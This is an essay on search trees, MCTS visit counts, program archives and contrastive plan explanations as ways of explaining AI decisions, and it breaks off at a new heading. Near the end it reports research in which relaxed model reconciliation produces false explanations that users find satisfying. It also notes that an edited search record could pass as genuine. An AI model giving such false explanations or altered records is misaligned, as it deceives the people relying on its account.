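# Search trees and program archives as explanations of AI decisions

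## Search records, policy networks and what counts as an explanation

Many AI systems reach a decision by search. A chess program tries out moves and replies before it plays. An emergency-response planner simulates what might follow each possible dispatch. An evolutionary coding system writes many programs, scores them and builds on the better ones. Such systems can save their work as they search. For a game or planning program, the saved work is a search tree, the branching structure of situations and actions that the program examined. For a coding system, it is a candidate archive, the collection of programs it generated, with their scores and the earlier programs each was built from. The term "search record" covers both.

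The main alternative is a policy network, a neural network that maps a situation directly to a choice or to a probability for each possible action. It works in a single forward pass, one run from input to output, and produces no list of examined alternatives. Some researchers have therefore hoped that search records could explain decisions in a way that a network alone cannot. Whether they do depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what one requires of an explanation.

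### Minimax search

Minimax is the classic search method for two-player games. The program draws a branch for each move it could make, then a branch for each reply, and so on down to some depth. Chess is far too large to search to the end, so the program scores each position at the depth limit, a step called leaf evaluation. It then carries the scores back up the tree, keeping the highest score where it moves and the lowest where the opponent moves, since a competent opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

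*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives a small example in which the program can play *a* or *b* and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to *a* lead to positions worth 3 and 6, so *a* is worth 3. The first reply to *b* leads to a position worth 2, so *b* is worth at most 2, whatever the other reply leads to, and the program can play *a* without examining that reply. With this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, the program may need to score only about a thousand positions in a tree with a million leaves.

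The tree that remains proves that *a* is the better move, given the leaf scores. But it doesn't record what would have followed the other reply to *b*, because the program never searched that reply.

Taking the leaf scores as given assumes a lot. In older chess programs, the score is a weighted sum of features that people chose, such as material, mobility and king safety. Plaat calls such formulas crude approximations in almost all games, but a reader can at least recompute one and see which term made the difference.

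### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax looks at every move that it cannot rule out. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) samples. It grows a tree by repeated simulation and spends most simulations on the branches that look best so far. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current situation, the program walks down the tree, at each node taking the action that scores highest under a selection rule, until it reaches something it has not yet tried.
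2. Expansion. It adds the new situation to the tree as a node.
3. Evaluation. It estimates how good the new situation is. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game and noted who won. Later ones take the estimate from a neural network.
4. Backup. It carries the result back along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of each node it passed through and updating each node's value estimate, which is the average result so far.

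In another of Plaat's miniature examples, the first random game after move *a* ends in a win and the first after *b* in a loss. The next two simulations both start with *a* and end in wins. The record now holds three visits and three wins for *a*, and one visit and no wins for *b*. If the program stops there, it plays *a* and rejects *b* because of one random game. The tree doesn't include the moves of that game, since the program keeps only the result. A real search typically runs 1,000 to 10,000 simulations, so a single unlucky game matters much less.

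The best-known system to join MCTS to a neural network is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, taught chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules. One network returns both a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The program uses the estimate as its leaf evaluation. It uses the probabilities in the selection step, where it takes the action with the highest value of

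Q + c·P·√N/(1+n)

Here Q is the value estimate of the action, and P is its prior, the probability that the policy network gave it before the search examined it. N is the number of simulations that have already chosen an action at this node, n is the number that chose this particular action, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. An action with a high prior and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as its visits increase. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces the rule to work by Rosin in 2011. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), the rule's designers arrived at it by hand, but the visits it produces come close to the exact solution of a known optimisation problem, which is roughly to balance high value in the simulations against staying close to the network's prior.

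When time runs out, the program usually plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest value estimate. Plaat points out that a high average may rest on a handful of simulations, while a high visit count means that the average stayed high over many. During training, a program may instead pick moves at random in proportion to their visits. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) accordingly defines the output of the whole search as the visit counts, each divided by the total.

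Some invented numbers show how this can surprise a reader of the record. Suppose c is 1.5, values run from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has a prior of 0.8, 80 visits and a value estimate of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.199, 20 visits and a value estimate of 0.55. The rule gives A about 0.65 and B about 0.69, so the next simulation would go to B. If time runs out first, the program plays A, although its estimate for B is higher. A third move, C, has a prior of 0.001 and no visits. If the program counts untried moves as worth 0, C scores 0.015, and the program would need well over 100,000 simulations before it tried C. C may be the best move on the board, but the record would show only its prior and zero visits.

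*AlphaViT* (2024) lists four numbers in its description of AlphaZero's search, and a saved record can hold all of them for every action in the tree: the visit count, the summed value, the average value and the prior. The records get big. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish, an alpha-beta program, about 70 million. At a minute a move, as in their matches, that comes to nearly five million positions per move for AlphaZero and over four billion for Stockfish.

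### What a forward pass leaves behind

AlphaZero's network can also choose a move without search, by taking the one with the highest probability. This leaves a list of move probabilities, one number for the expected result, and the activations (the network's intermediate values), which an engineer can save but which are unlabeled. There is no expected reply or line of play, and each rejected move has only a probability listed beside it.

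The network learned those probabilities from search. In training, Silver and colleagues adjusted it so that its probabilities moved towards the visit shares from its own searches, and its value estimate towards the results of its own games. It therefore condenses the conclusions of a vast number of searches without keeping their trees. *Explainable Search*, by Baier and Kaisers, cites Sequeira and colleagues for the general point that an agent that learns a policy may rank one action above another, but the "why" gets lost in the learning.

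Search systems can themselves use networks, though. An AlphaZero-style search runs a forward pass at nearly every node it adds, so a thousand simulations contain up to a thousand forward passes.

### The archive of an evolutionary coding system

Evolutionary coding systems search among programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system by four parts: a task with an evaluator that runs and scores code, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that write changes, and a procedure that selects programs for the next round. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve established the approach.

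In each round, the system picks a parent program from the archive and puts its code into a prompt, usually with feedback from earlier attempts and sometimes with other programs as examples. A language model returns an edited version. The evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the system stores the result. In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, the typical run had 100 rounds, about as many programs, and about 134 calls to a language model. Their format for a full archive has the following fields.

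| Field | What the archive holds | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The full text of every program | Compare a program with its parent line by line |
| Parents | The program or programs it came from, and the kind of step (mutation, recombination, refinement, repair) | Follow the lineage back to the starting program, and count dead branches |
| Prompts | The exact text the language model received | Give the same input to the same model again, or to another |
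| Scores | The evaluator's result, with measures specific to the task | See where the run improved |
| Errors and outputs | Error messages, execution logs, timings | Find out how a failed program failed |
| Run settings | Task, models, budget, evaluator command, software dependencies | Run a stored program again under the original conditions |

Few archives are this full by default. Different frameworks log different parts of the search, and Pelleriti and colleagues left out runs that they could not re-run against the original evaluator. A log of scores alone, which is often all that published results provide, would support almost none of the uses in the right-hand column. Even a full archive records only the prompt and the resulting code for the most important step, not the process inside the language model that turned one into the other.

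### Audit trail and explanation

A search record is an audit trail, an ordered account of what happened, whereas an explanation answers someone's why-question. People who review decisions for a living distinguish the two, although they are easy to confuse because a good explanation often cites the record. The US Army's after-action review, a debriefing method for training exercises, has separate steps for identifying what happened and examining why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) kept both steps when they tested a version of the method for AI agents in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Pelleriti and colleagues likewise built two tools, a dataset of what their coding systems did and a separate package for finding out why. The package re-runs a recorded step, either unchanged or with one thing altered, to test what made the difference.

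Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation needs an audience. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that some formal theories, such as Salmon's, take the parts of an explanation to be objective features of the world, while others, such as Hempel and Oppenheim's, make explanation relative to a body of evidence. On Salmon's view, a full causal record of a decision might count as its explanation even if nobody read it. Defining an explanation as an answer to a question takes the communicative side, so the same record can explain a decision to one reader but not to another.

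Why-questions also tend to be narrower than they look. Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who hears that a bishop move will put pressure on a rook and wonders whether a knight move would work just as well. The knight move is the foil, the alternative the student has in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" Researchers in AI planning have built a theory on questions of this kind. For MCTS, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, distinguish why, why-not and what-if questions, and observe that visit counts and value estimates do not by themselves answer any of them.

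In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) judge explanations by their soundness and completeness, terms borrowed from logic. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete if it includes everything that produced the decision ("the whole truth"). Both are matters of degree. An explanation is less sound if it describes a simple set of rules when the system adds up weighted features, and less complete if it covers only part of the system's reasoning.

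In the invented chess position above, the natural explanation, "The program played A because it rated A highest", is unsound because the program rated B higher. "It played A because A had the most visits" is sound but badly incomplete, because it omits the prior of 0.8, which is probably why A got most of the visits. Printing the entire tree would be a sound and complete explanation of the search, but it would not show how the network computed 0.8.

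Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people without a computing background song recommendations from a program that combined similar listeners' tastes with 100 decision trees, and varied how sound and how complete the printed explanations were. The group with the soundest and most complete explanations produced three of the four best scores for understanding the program, while most of the group with middling explanations scored near the bottom. More complete explanations take longer to read, and the researchers had expected the middling ones to serve people best. At very low soundness, where the explanation reduced the 100 trees to a single feature, people found the task more taxing and lost trust in what they read. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. With about four people per group, this is only a hint, and a song recommender is much smaller than a chess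 tree.

### Who is asking

How much soundness and completeness an answer needs depends on who wants it. Three kinds of asker matter most for search records.

The developer wants to repair the system. Khanna and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between a failure, which is a visibly bad decision, and a fault, which is the mistaken reasoning behind it. A developer who sees the failure needs the record to find the fault, and can run the search again if the record doesn't contain enough information. But Baier and Kaisers concede that a tree with thousands of annotated nodes is hard to understand, even for the person who designed the search.

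The person affected has to live with the decision or act on it. This may be a patient, or the relative in one of Khanna and colleagues' examples who must decide whether to follow an AI system's advice about a grandparent's care. Such a person has little time and usually wants to know why the system reached this decision rather than a particular alternative. The system's average accuracy doesn't answer that question. They also cannot easily check whether an explanation is sound, so a plausible but false one is more dangerous for them than for the developer.

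The investigator arrives after something has gone wrong or someone has sued. An accident inspector, a regulator or a court may care about the audit trail for its own sake: what the system had examined by a given moment, whether it ever considered the safer option, and whether anyone has changed the file since. An investigator needs a missing node accounted for even if it could not have changed the decision, like the fourth leaf in Plaat's small tree.

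## The view that the search record is the explanation

On one view, if a program decides by search and saves a record of that search, the record is already an explanation, so nobody has to construct one afterwards. A group at Oregon State University, which built an agent for a strategy game called Tug of War, states this view most clearly. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that the tree from each decision contains the agent's whole rationale, and is in that sense a "sound and complete explanation" of how the agent decided. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) calls the tree a "sound certificate of the decision".

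Dodge and colleagues take the terms "sound" and "complete" from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), which keeps their meanings from the 2013 song-recommender study, where "sound" meant nothing but the truth and "complete" meant the whole truth. A full search tree seems to meet both standards because it is all of the program's own working. In computer science, a certificate is evidence that lets people check an answer without repeating the work of finding it. Building a search tree may take thousands of runs of a neural network, but checking the final choice against the saved tree only requires comparing numbers.

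The group came to this view after a disappointing experiment with an agent that did not search. They gave 124 people maps of what the agent attended to, bars showing the rewards it expected, both, or neither. People who got both described how the agent worked better than people who got neither, but in every group, how well people predicted its next action varied widely from one decision to the next. Dodge and colleagues suspected that people struggled to form a coherent model of the agent because it had no coherent model itself, so they built an agent that plans by looking ahead.

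### The choice follows from the record

Suppose a program can play move A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program scores each of the four resulting positions by its own chance of winning from there.

| Move and reply | Leaf score | Change to this score alone that would make the program play B |
|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | 0.6 | A fall below 0.2 |
| A, second reply | 0.4 | A fall below 0.2 |
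| B, first reply | 0.9 | None |
| B, second reply | 0.2 | A rise above 0.4 |

Under minimax, a move's value is the score it leads to after the opponent's best reply. That makes A worth 0.4 and B worth 0.2, so the program plays A. Anyone who has the four scores and knows the rule will get the same answer.

The program rejected B because of a single leaf, the position after the second reply. If the program misjudged that position and its true value is 0.5, then B is worth 0.5 and the program should have played it. The 0.9 may be the first number a reader notices, but it doesn't affect the decision, because a competent opponent won't choose the reply that leads to that position.

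This role in the decision distinguishes the tree from an explanation produced afterwards. Baier and Kaisers list several methods for producing such later explanations for agents that don't search. Some train a simpler model to imitate the agent and explain the imitation. Others learn to translate the agent's actions into the kind of explanation people give for their own behavior. Such an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the agent, because it played no part in the decision. The score of 0.2 did play a part, as anyone can confirm by changing it. Lu and colleagues likewise prefer explanations grounded in the actual decision process to summaries written afterwards.

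In MCTS the last step is just as mechanical, since the program usually plays the most visited move. The visit counts also follow from a rule. In an AlphaZero-style search with no added randomness, someone with the priors, the leaf evaluations and the selection formula could in principle replay the search and get the same counts. If the program plays random games or simulates chance events, the record must also include their outcomes.

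*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) makes a version of this argument outside games. It describes software that chooses which of several services should carry out a request. The software removes the candidates that break a policy, takes the highest-ranked of the rest, and saves the candidates, the reasons for each rejection and the winner's score. Using only the saved records, without the software or the policies, Chernov re-derived all ten decisions tested. An ordinary log of approvals and refusals wouldn't allow this, because it doesn't list the alternatives.

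The result holds, but it shows only that the choice follows from the recorded ranking, which is close to guaranteed if the software saved the ranking correctly. One record lists a score of 2.00 for the winning candidate without showing how it was produced, and Chernov did not evaluate the ranking stage. Similarly, the tree in the example above shows that the leaf score of 0.2 determined the outcome, but not why the score was 0.2.

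### Steps that people can check one at a time

Real trees have more than four leaves. The Tug of War agent's search produces 3,000 for each decision, and Lam and colleagues concede that a person may never fully understand the reasoning in such a tree, especially if the agent plays better than any human. Their argument is that nobody has to. The tree breaks the decision into small steps, and a person can examine one step without following the rest:

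- The program predicts the situation that an action will lead to. Someone who knows the game can tell whether that situation is possible.
- It scores a leaf. Someone can compare the score with their own judgement, or with the score of a very similar leaf.
- It prunes, dropping some actions without searching them. Someone can ask whether a dropped action deserved a look.

Judging a step usually takes less skill than judging the decision. A club player can't tell whether a much stronger program chose the best move, but may well notice that it scored a lost endgame as a win. In the two-move example, a person who doubts the choice of A can look at the position after the second reply to B and judge whether 0.2 is about right, without having to compare A and B as plans.

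Lam and colleagues argue that when an agent maps situations straight to actions, people can find flaws only in whole decisions. People may catch an obviously bad action, or see that the agent attended to something irrelevant. A strong agent will seldom make such obvious mistakes.

How much there is to check depends on the system. A chess program knows the rules, so the positions it predicts are always legal, but an agent that has learned how its environment behaves can predict things that could never happen. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't change the result of the search, given the leaf scores. The Tug of War agent, which may have tens of thousands of possible actions, keeps only the 20 that a learned ranking puts highest. If the ranking is wrong, the best action may be missing, and the tree won't show what it would have led to.

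Lam and colleagues also claim that an agent with perfect learned components would play perfectly, so any weak play must come from something it learned badly. This assumes that the search procedure adds no errors of its own. In Tug of War, both players act at once, and their units beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. In games like that, a rule that always picks one best action can lose to an opponent who anticipates it, even if every score in the tree is correct. A person could therefore approve every step and still miss a fault in the rule that combines them.

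### What an agent without search has lost

The remaining argument is that an agent that doesn't search keeps no record of alternatives, so it has nothing to offer in place of a search tree, even a flawed one. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training loses the "why" that Baier and Kaisers speak of. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The reward often arrives late, and training passes it back to the actions that led to it, adjusting their values a little each time. The agent keeps the final values but not the experiences that produced them.

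A searching agent works out its reasons again at each decision and can save them. Baier and Kaisers therefore propose keeping the entire search tree and using it to explain what might happen after a decision, how likely it is, and what the agent currently plans to do in each case. They give the example of a search-and-rescue robot in a partly collapsed building. Without a tree, the robot might report only that going left gives an 11% higher probability of clearing the first floor within ten minutes. Its supervisor would want to know what could happen on the left and which other outcomes the robot had considered.

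Engineers can recover some of this information by other means. Sequeira and Gervasio count how often an agent met each situation and what followed, then use the counts to pick out short video clips of revealing moments. They say the clips are not explanations, only material that helps people interpret the agent. Baier and Kaisers reply that these counts give summary frequencies of whatever events someone chose to track. Engineers can also run a trained agent forward in a simulator to see where a rejected action would have led. The result may be very informative about the action, but the agent did not consider that outcome when it chose. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim than "the why is lost", namely that any alternatives engineers add for an agent that doesn't search are not ones it weighed.

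### The same claim for program archives

Developers of evolutionary coding systems make a similar claim. *EvoGit* (Huang, Cheng and Tan, 2025) describes 16 language-model agents that edit a shared body of code through Git, a version-control tool. Each accepted edit adds a node to a graph. The node holds a complete copy of the code and links to the one or two versions it came from. The agents built a promotional website and a program that itself evolves solutions to the bin-packing problem (fitting items into as few bins as possible). Huang and colleagues say the graph permanently records every modification from the first stub to the finished product, so anyone can audit the development, replay it or return to an earlier version. They published both histories in full.

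The case for the archive is similar to the case for the tree. The archive shows the edits that led from the first version to the final program. EvoGit prompts its agents to make small, local changes, so a programmer can check one edit without understanding the whole project. The graph can also keep failed branches alongside the successful one.

In one respect, the archive has a better claim than the search tree to be the explanation, because people can read code, while a leaf score is only a number. An archive may also contain stated reasons. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a system that saves, for each repair to a program, the test that prompted it, the text of the failure and the language model's own explanation. The paper's case studies trace lines of the finished program to the failures that shaped them. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which each candidate's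 record can include its scores, its code changes and the model's reasoning, though the people interviewed for the paper found the volume overwhelming.

Huang and colleagues' claim about EvoGit needs a qualification, however. "Every modification" means every accepted one, because the system discards proposals that its agents reject. An agent compares each new version with its parent, using evidence such as compiler messages and test reports, and judges whether it is a meaningful improvement. Because no fixed rule determines that judgment, a reader can follow the lineage step by step but cannot re-derive an acceptance the way anyone can re-derive the choice of A from 0.4 and 0.2. Systems that score every candidate with an automatic evaluator come closer to allowing this, but even they usually involve chance in choosing which program to build on.

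### What the view depends on

The view holds in practice only if the record contains every number the search used. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. The program played a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, including one at 100%. The search had also used a second statistic, the average result of simulations in which a move came up either immediately or later. The 100% move did slightly worse on this statistic than the move the program played. Without it, the record would not show why the search spent 1,111 simulations on the move it played.

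The leaf scores must also be acceptable without further explanation, or be open to a separate check. In a position from Breakthrough, a race to the far side of the board, the program of Kowalski and colleagues found a forced win within two turns. The leaves that mattered were actual ends of the game, so the tree proved the win without relying on estimates. Most search trees don't reach the end of the game, so their leaf scores come from random play or a neural network. The reasons behind a trained network's scores are lost, as they are for the decisions of an agent that doesn't search.

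Readers must also be able to understand the situations in the tree, which Lam and colleagues count as a precondition of their approach. Their agent plans over descriptions that people can interpret, such as the number of troops in each area, but other systems search over learned internal codes with no evident meaning. Readers must then be able to find the decisive step among thousands. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) balance soundness and completeness against the principle that an explanation should not overwhelm people, and Dodge and colleagues admit that it is hard to display such a large tree in a way that makes even one decision understandable.

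Whether the search record explains a decision also depends on what the reader asks. A reader who asks "why not C?" can get an answer only if C is in the tree with enough simulations beneath it. The question must also be about the program. Someone who watches a program to learn the game may instead want to know what makes a position bad, which is a question about the game.

Finally, the saved file must be a complete, unaltered record of the search that actually took place. A tree that someone edited or regenerated later could be just as internally consistent and lead to the same move by the same rule.

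## The view that people need the problem explained, not the search

Someone who asks a planning program why it chose an action may not care how it searched. Most researchers in explainable planning start from this observation. They hold that a good answer describes the problem: what conditions the actions require, what resources they use, and which goals conflict. On this view, even an accurate record of the search can fail to answer the person's question.

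These planners work from a written model of the problem, which lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. The planner returns a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) cites a maxim that such models should contain "axioms, not advice". A model describes what can happen and leaves the choice of actions to the planner, so a user can understand it without knowing how the planner works.

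Fox and colleagues argue that rewriting the algorithm's steps in ordinary language "is not what is required". Many planners choose actions by a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Telling a user that an action lowered this estimate amounts to "it got me closer to the goal", which the user had already assumed. For the same reason, a difference in heuristic values doesn't answer "why not?" unless someone translates it into terms that mean something to the user. In the earlier two-move example, the leaf scores of 0.4 and 0.2 determine the choice, but a user who hears them learns only that the program preferred A.

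### Six questions about a plan

Fox and colleagues list six questions that a planner should be able to answer.

| Question | What an answer has to show |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Which later action or goal depends on this action or, if the user has an alternative in mind, why the plan doesn't use it |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in a plan that uses the alternative, or evidence that such a plan is no better |
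| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | A comparison on the measure the user names, which may not be the one the planner used |
| Why can't you do that? | That the action's conditions don't hold, or that no plan could reach the goal afterwards |
| Why do I need to replan now? | Which fact the plan relied on has changed |
| Why do I not need to replan now? | That the surprise doesn't affect the plan, or that the user should have expected it |

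Some of the answers are short and don't mention nodes, visit counts or heuristic values. One planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because, by the evening peak, the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. An underwater vehicle discovered at time 215 of its mission that two waypoints were not connected. Its plan relied on that connection at time 401, so the monitoring software could identify both the fact that had changed and the action it would block.

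### A worked example with two rovers

In the main example of Fox and colleagues, two rovers have to transmit rock data from one waypoint, soil data from another, and an image. In the planner's solution, Rover0 handles the rock and Rover1 does the rest, and the plan takes 53.003 time units. A user asks why Rover1 didn't take the rock sample. The answer takes three steps:

1. Turn the question into a constraint. Fox and colleagues delete Rover0's rock-sampling action from the model.
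2. Run the same planner on the changed model. Rover1 now does all three jobs, and the plan takes 63.006.
3. Compare the two plans. The user's alternative takes 10.003 units longer.

The schedules show where the extra time comes from. In the original plan, Rover0 transmits the rock data between times 18 and 28, while Rover1 is busy elsewhere. In the new plan, Rover1 transmits the image, the soil data and the rock data one after another, and the 10-unit rock transmission doesn't start until time 53.

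The user might then ask why Rover1 does everything in the new plan. When Fox and colleagues require at least one action from Rover0, the planner sends it on a pointless drive. When they require Rover0 to achieve one of the goals, the planner finds no plan. Rover0 cannot reach the soil site, and only Rover1 carries the camera that can take the image, so the rock sample is the only useful job Rover0 can do.

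That last fact is the best explanation in the exchange, and it would hold no matter which planner solved the problem. Someone reading a search record would have to infer it from the lack of branches in which Rover0 does anything else useful. Replanning did not produce it either, because the new plans showed only that the alternatives were worse or failed. Fox and colleagues had to go back to the model to find out why.

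### Explaining the algorithm or explaining the model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, put the idea formally. They write planning as

A : Π × τ ↦ π

Here A is the algorithm, Π is the problem, τ is a property the solution should have, such as the lowest cost, and π is the plan. The user asks "why π?" or "why not π′?", where π′ is the foil. A successful explanation lets the user verify either that the algorithm would not return π′ for this problem and property, or that π′ would also qualify but is no better than π. In the rover example, τ is a short duration, π takes 53.003 and π′ takes 63.006.

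Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish algorithm-based explanations, which explain the algorithm (A), from model-based explanations, which explain the problem (Π). Algorithm-based explanations include interactive visualizations of a search tree. Model-based explanations may help users reason through the problem or correct their misunderstanding of it. Chakraborti and colleagues also match each kind of explanation to the people it serves.

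| Person | Explanation of the algorithm | Help with reasoning through the problem | Correction of the person's picture of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Domain designer, who writes the model | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Algorithm designer | Yes | No | No |

On this view, only algorithm designers need explanations of the algorithm, because anyone with the problem model can check a plan's properties, whatever method produced the plan. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still makes this division, sorting explanations in planning by whether they concern the algorithm, the problem model or the plan.

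The table is a classification, not an experimental result, and has no row for the investigator. Replanning after an accident can show that a safer option existed and what trade-offs it would have involved, but not whether the planner examined that option at the time. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, acknowledge that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process.

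### Replanning with the user's alternative

Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, automated the procedure from the rover example. Their software wraps around an existing planner, so users get answers from a planner and model they already trust. The user picks one of a fixed set of question types and fills in the actions. The software adds the matching constraint to the model, runs the planner, checks the new plan against the original model, and shows both plans with the difference in cost.

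Their warehouse example shows how a planner can satisfy a constraint without answering the user's question. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver pallets, and the original plan takes 20.003 units. Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, and the user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. When the planner is required to include that action, Tom loads the pallet and immediately puts it back down, and the plan takes 23.504 units. The user has to ask again, this time requiring Tom to deliver the pallet, to get the intended plan. That plan takes 21.505 units, 1.502 more than the original. Cashmore and colleagues suspect that no constraint can guarantee in advance that the user's action will serve a purpose.

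The case for this method rests partly on what people ask. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. About 90% of all the questions fitted one of seven contrastive forms. In the largest group, with 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", a foil that can be read into almost any why-question. Participants also saw plans, not search trees, so the study doesn't show whether people with a search record would have asked about the search.

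Replanning is usually fast enough for a conversation, at least on problems of the size tested. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from random questions, and the planner failed to solve 86 of them within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. For each original problem, the median extra wait for a first plan was under four seconds.

They then asked 20 volunteers to use the system until they were satisfied that they understood the warehouse plan. Ten saw the differences between the plans highlighted and the costs compared, and their median answer on a five-point satisfaction scale was 4. The other ten saw the same kind of alternative plans without the comparison, and their median was 3. Both groups had replanning, so the study tests the display more than the method. It also measured satisfaction rather than understanding. One person who saw the highlighted comparison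 still wanted to see the logic behind the choice of a specific action.

Many of the constraints from the random questions led to better plans than the original on harder problems. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing a single action shortened a plan of 256 units by about 85. A user who asks "why not?" may therefore be right, and replanning can reveal this, but it doesn't explain why the planner missed the better plan. Some constraints on the same problem also made the planner much faster, and Krarup and colleagues suggest that a misleading heuristic may have led it to a needlessly complicated solution. Someone would have to look at the search to confirm that.

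Contrastive answers can include the system's own reasoning. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that use their goals, beliefs and preferences to choose among plans written by programmers. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of the office. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

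Winikoff tested such answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones and trusted the system more after reading them. Explanations in general brought no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. These results are evidence against telling people everything, but not against records of the agent's reasoning, because the two-part answer comes from the same material as the six-part one, with the irrelevant parts filtered out.

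### Which goals exclude each other

A user shown a single alternative plan may wonder whether a different one would have worked. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, describe a tool that gives reasons covering every possible plan. The user first lists properties a plan might have, such as "package 3 reaches the orange house". The software then finds every minimal conflict, which is a set of properties that no plan can satisfy together, though some plan can satisfy the rest if any one is dropped. When the user asks why the current plan lacks a property, the software looks up the conflicts that contain it. To gain that property, the user would have to give up at least one of the other properties in each of those conflicts.

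One example has two trucks with three units of fuel each, eleven properties and ten minimal conflicts. A user might ask why the red truck doesn't avoid the road between the café and the packing station. One of the conflicts contains only that property and the requirement that packages 0 and 2 travel in the same truck, so the answer is that avoiding the road would mean splitting those packages between trucks.

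Eifler and Hoffmann tried the tool on six planning researchers from their own group, who had at most ten attempts to find the highest-scoring plan they could. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 attempts. The three who could not ask questions averaged 7.3 points, or 8.5 without one person who gave up after five attempts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were so few participants and all were experts familiar with the method.

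*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tries to bring the same explanations to lay people. It uses language models to translate a user's question into formal terms and the answer back into English, while a separate algorithm computes the conflicts. A parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner might be told that the plan would have to drop the children's sports match. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions and used the explanations less than intended, so Fouilhé and colleagues added a component that suggests questions. The main study, also with lay participants, compares this conversation with an interface built on fixed templates. Both versions explain conflicts between goals, so the study doesn't test whether an explanation of the search would have served people better.

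### Correcting the user's picture of the problem

Explaining the search helps a user who understands the problem but can't work through every plan. Other users misunderstand the problem itself. They may think that a door is open when it is locked, and a list of alternative plans won't necessarily reveal the mistake. Model reconciliation looks for the smallest correction to the user's understanding of the problem that would make the system's plan seem sensible to them.

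Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, define this in terms of logic. The system's beliefs imply some conclusion and the user's do not. An explanation is a set of statements to add to the user's beliefs and a set to remove, such that the conclusion then follows. With invented content, their small example runs like this:

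- The system believes that the bridge is closed, that if the bridge is closed the truck must take the long road, and that if the bridge is closed the ferry runs.
- The user believes that the bridge is open, and that if it is closed the truck must take the long road.
- The user asks why the truck is taking the long road. The explanation replaces "the bridge is open" with "the bridge is closed".

The explanation leaves out the ferry, which is irrelevant to the question, and the rule about the long road, which the user already knows. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, participants in an earlier user study could correctly identify the property of a plan that such explanations were meant to establish. In another study, people valued some corrections more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

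The method needs strong assumptions. Vasileiou and colleagues list three that are usual in this work: the system's model is correct, the system has at least an approximate model of what the user believes, and neither model contains uncertainty. They relax the third by attaching weights to beliefs, then look for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable to the user while conflicting as little as possible with what the user already believes.

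This approach also risks deceiving users. Chakraborti and colleagues describe work in which researchers dropped the requirement that the correction be true of the system's model, and the method then produced false explanations that users would find satisfying. A user can't tell these from true ones without independent access to the model.

### When no plan exists

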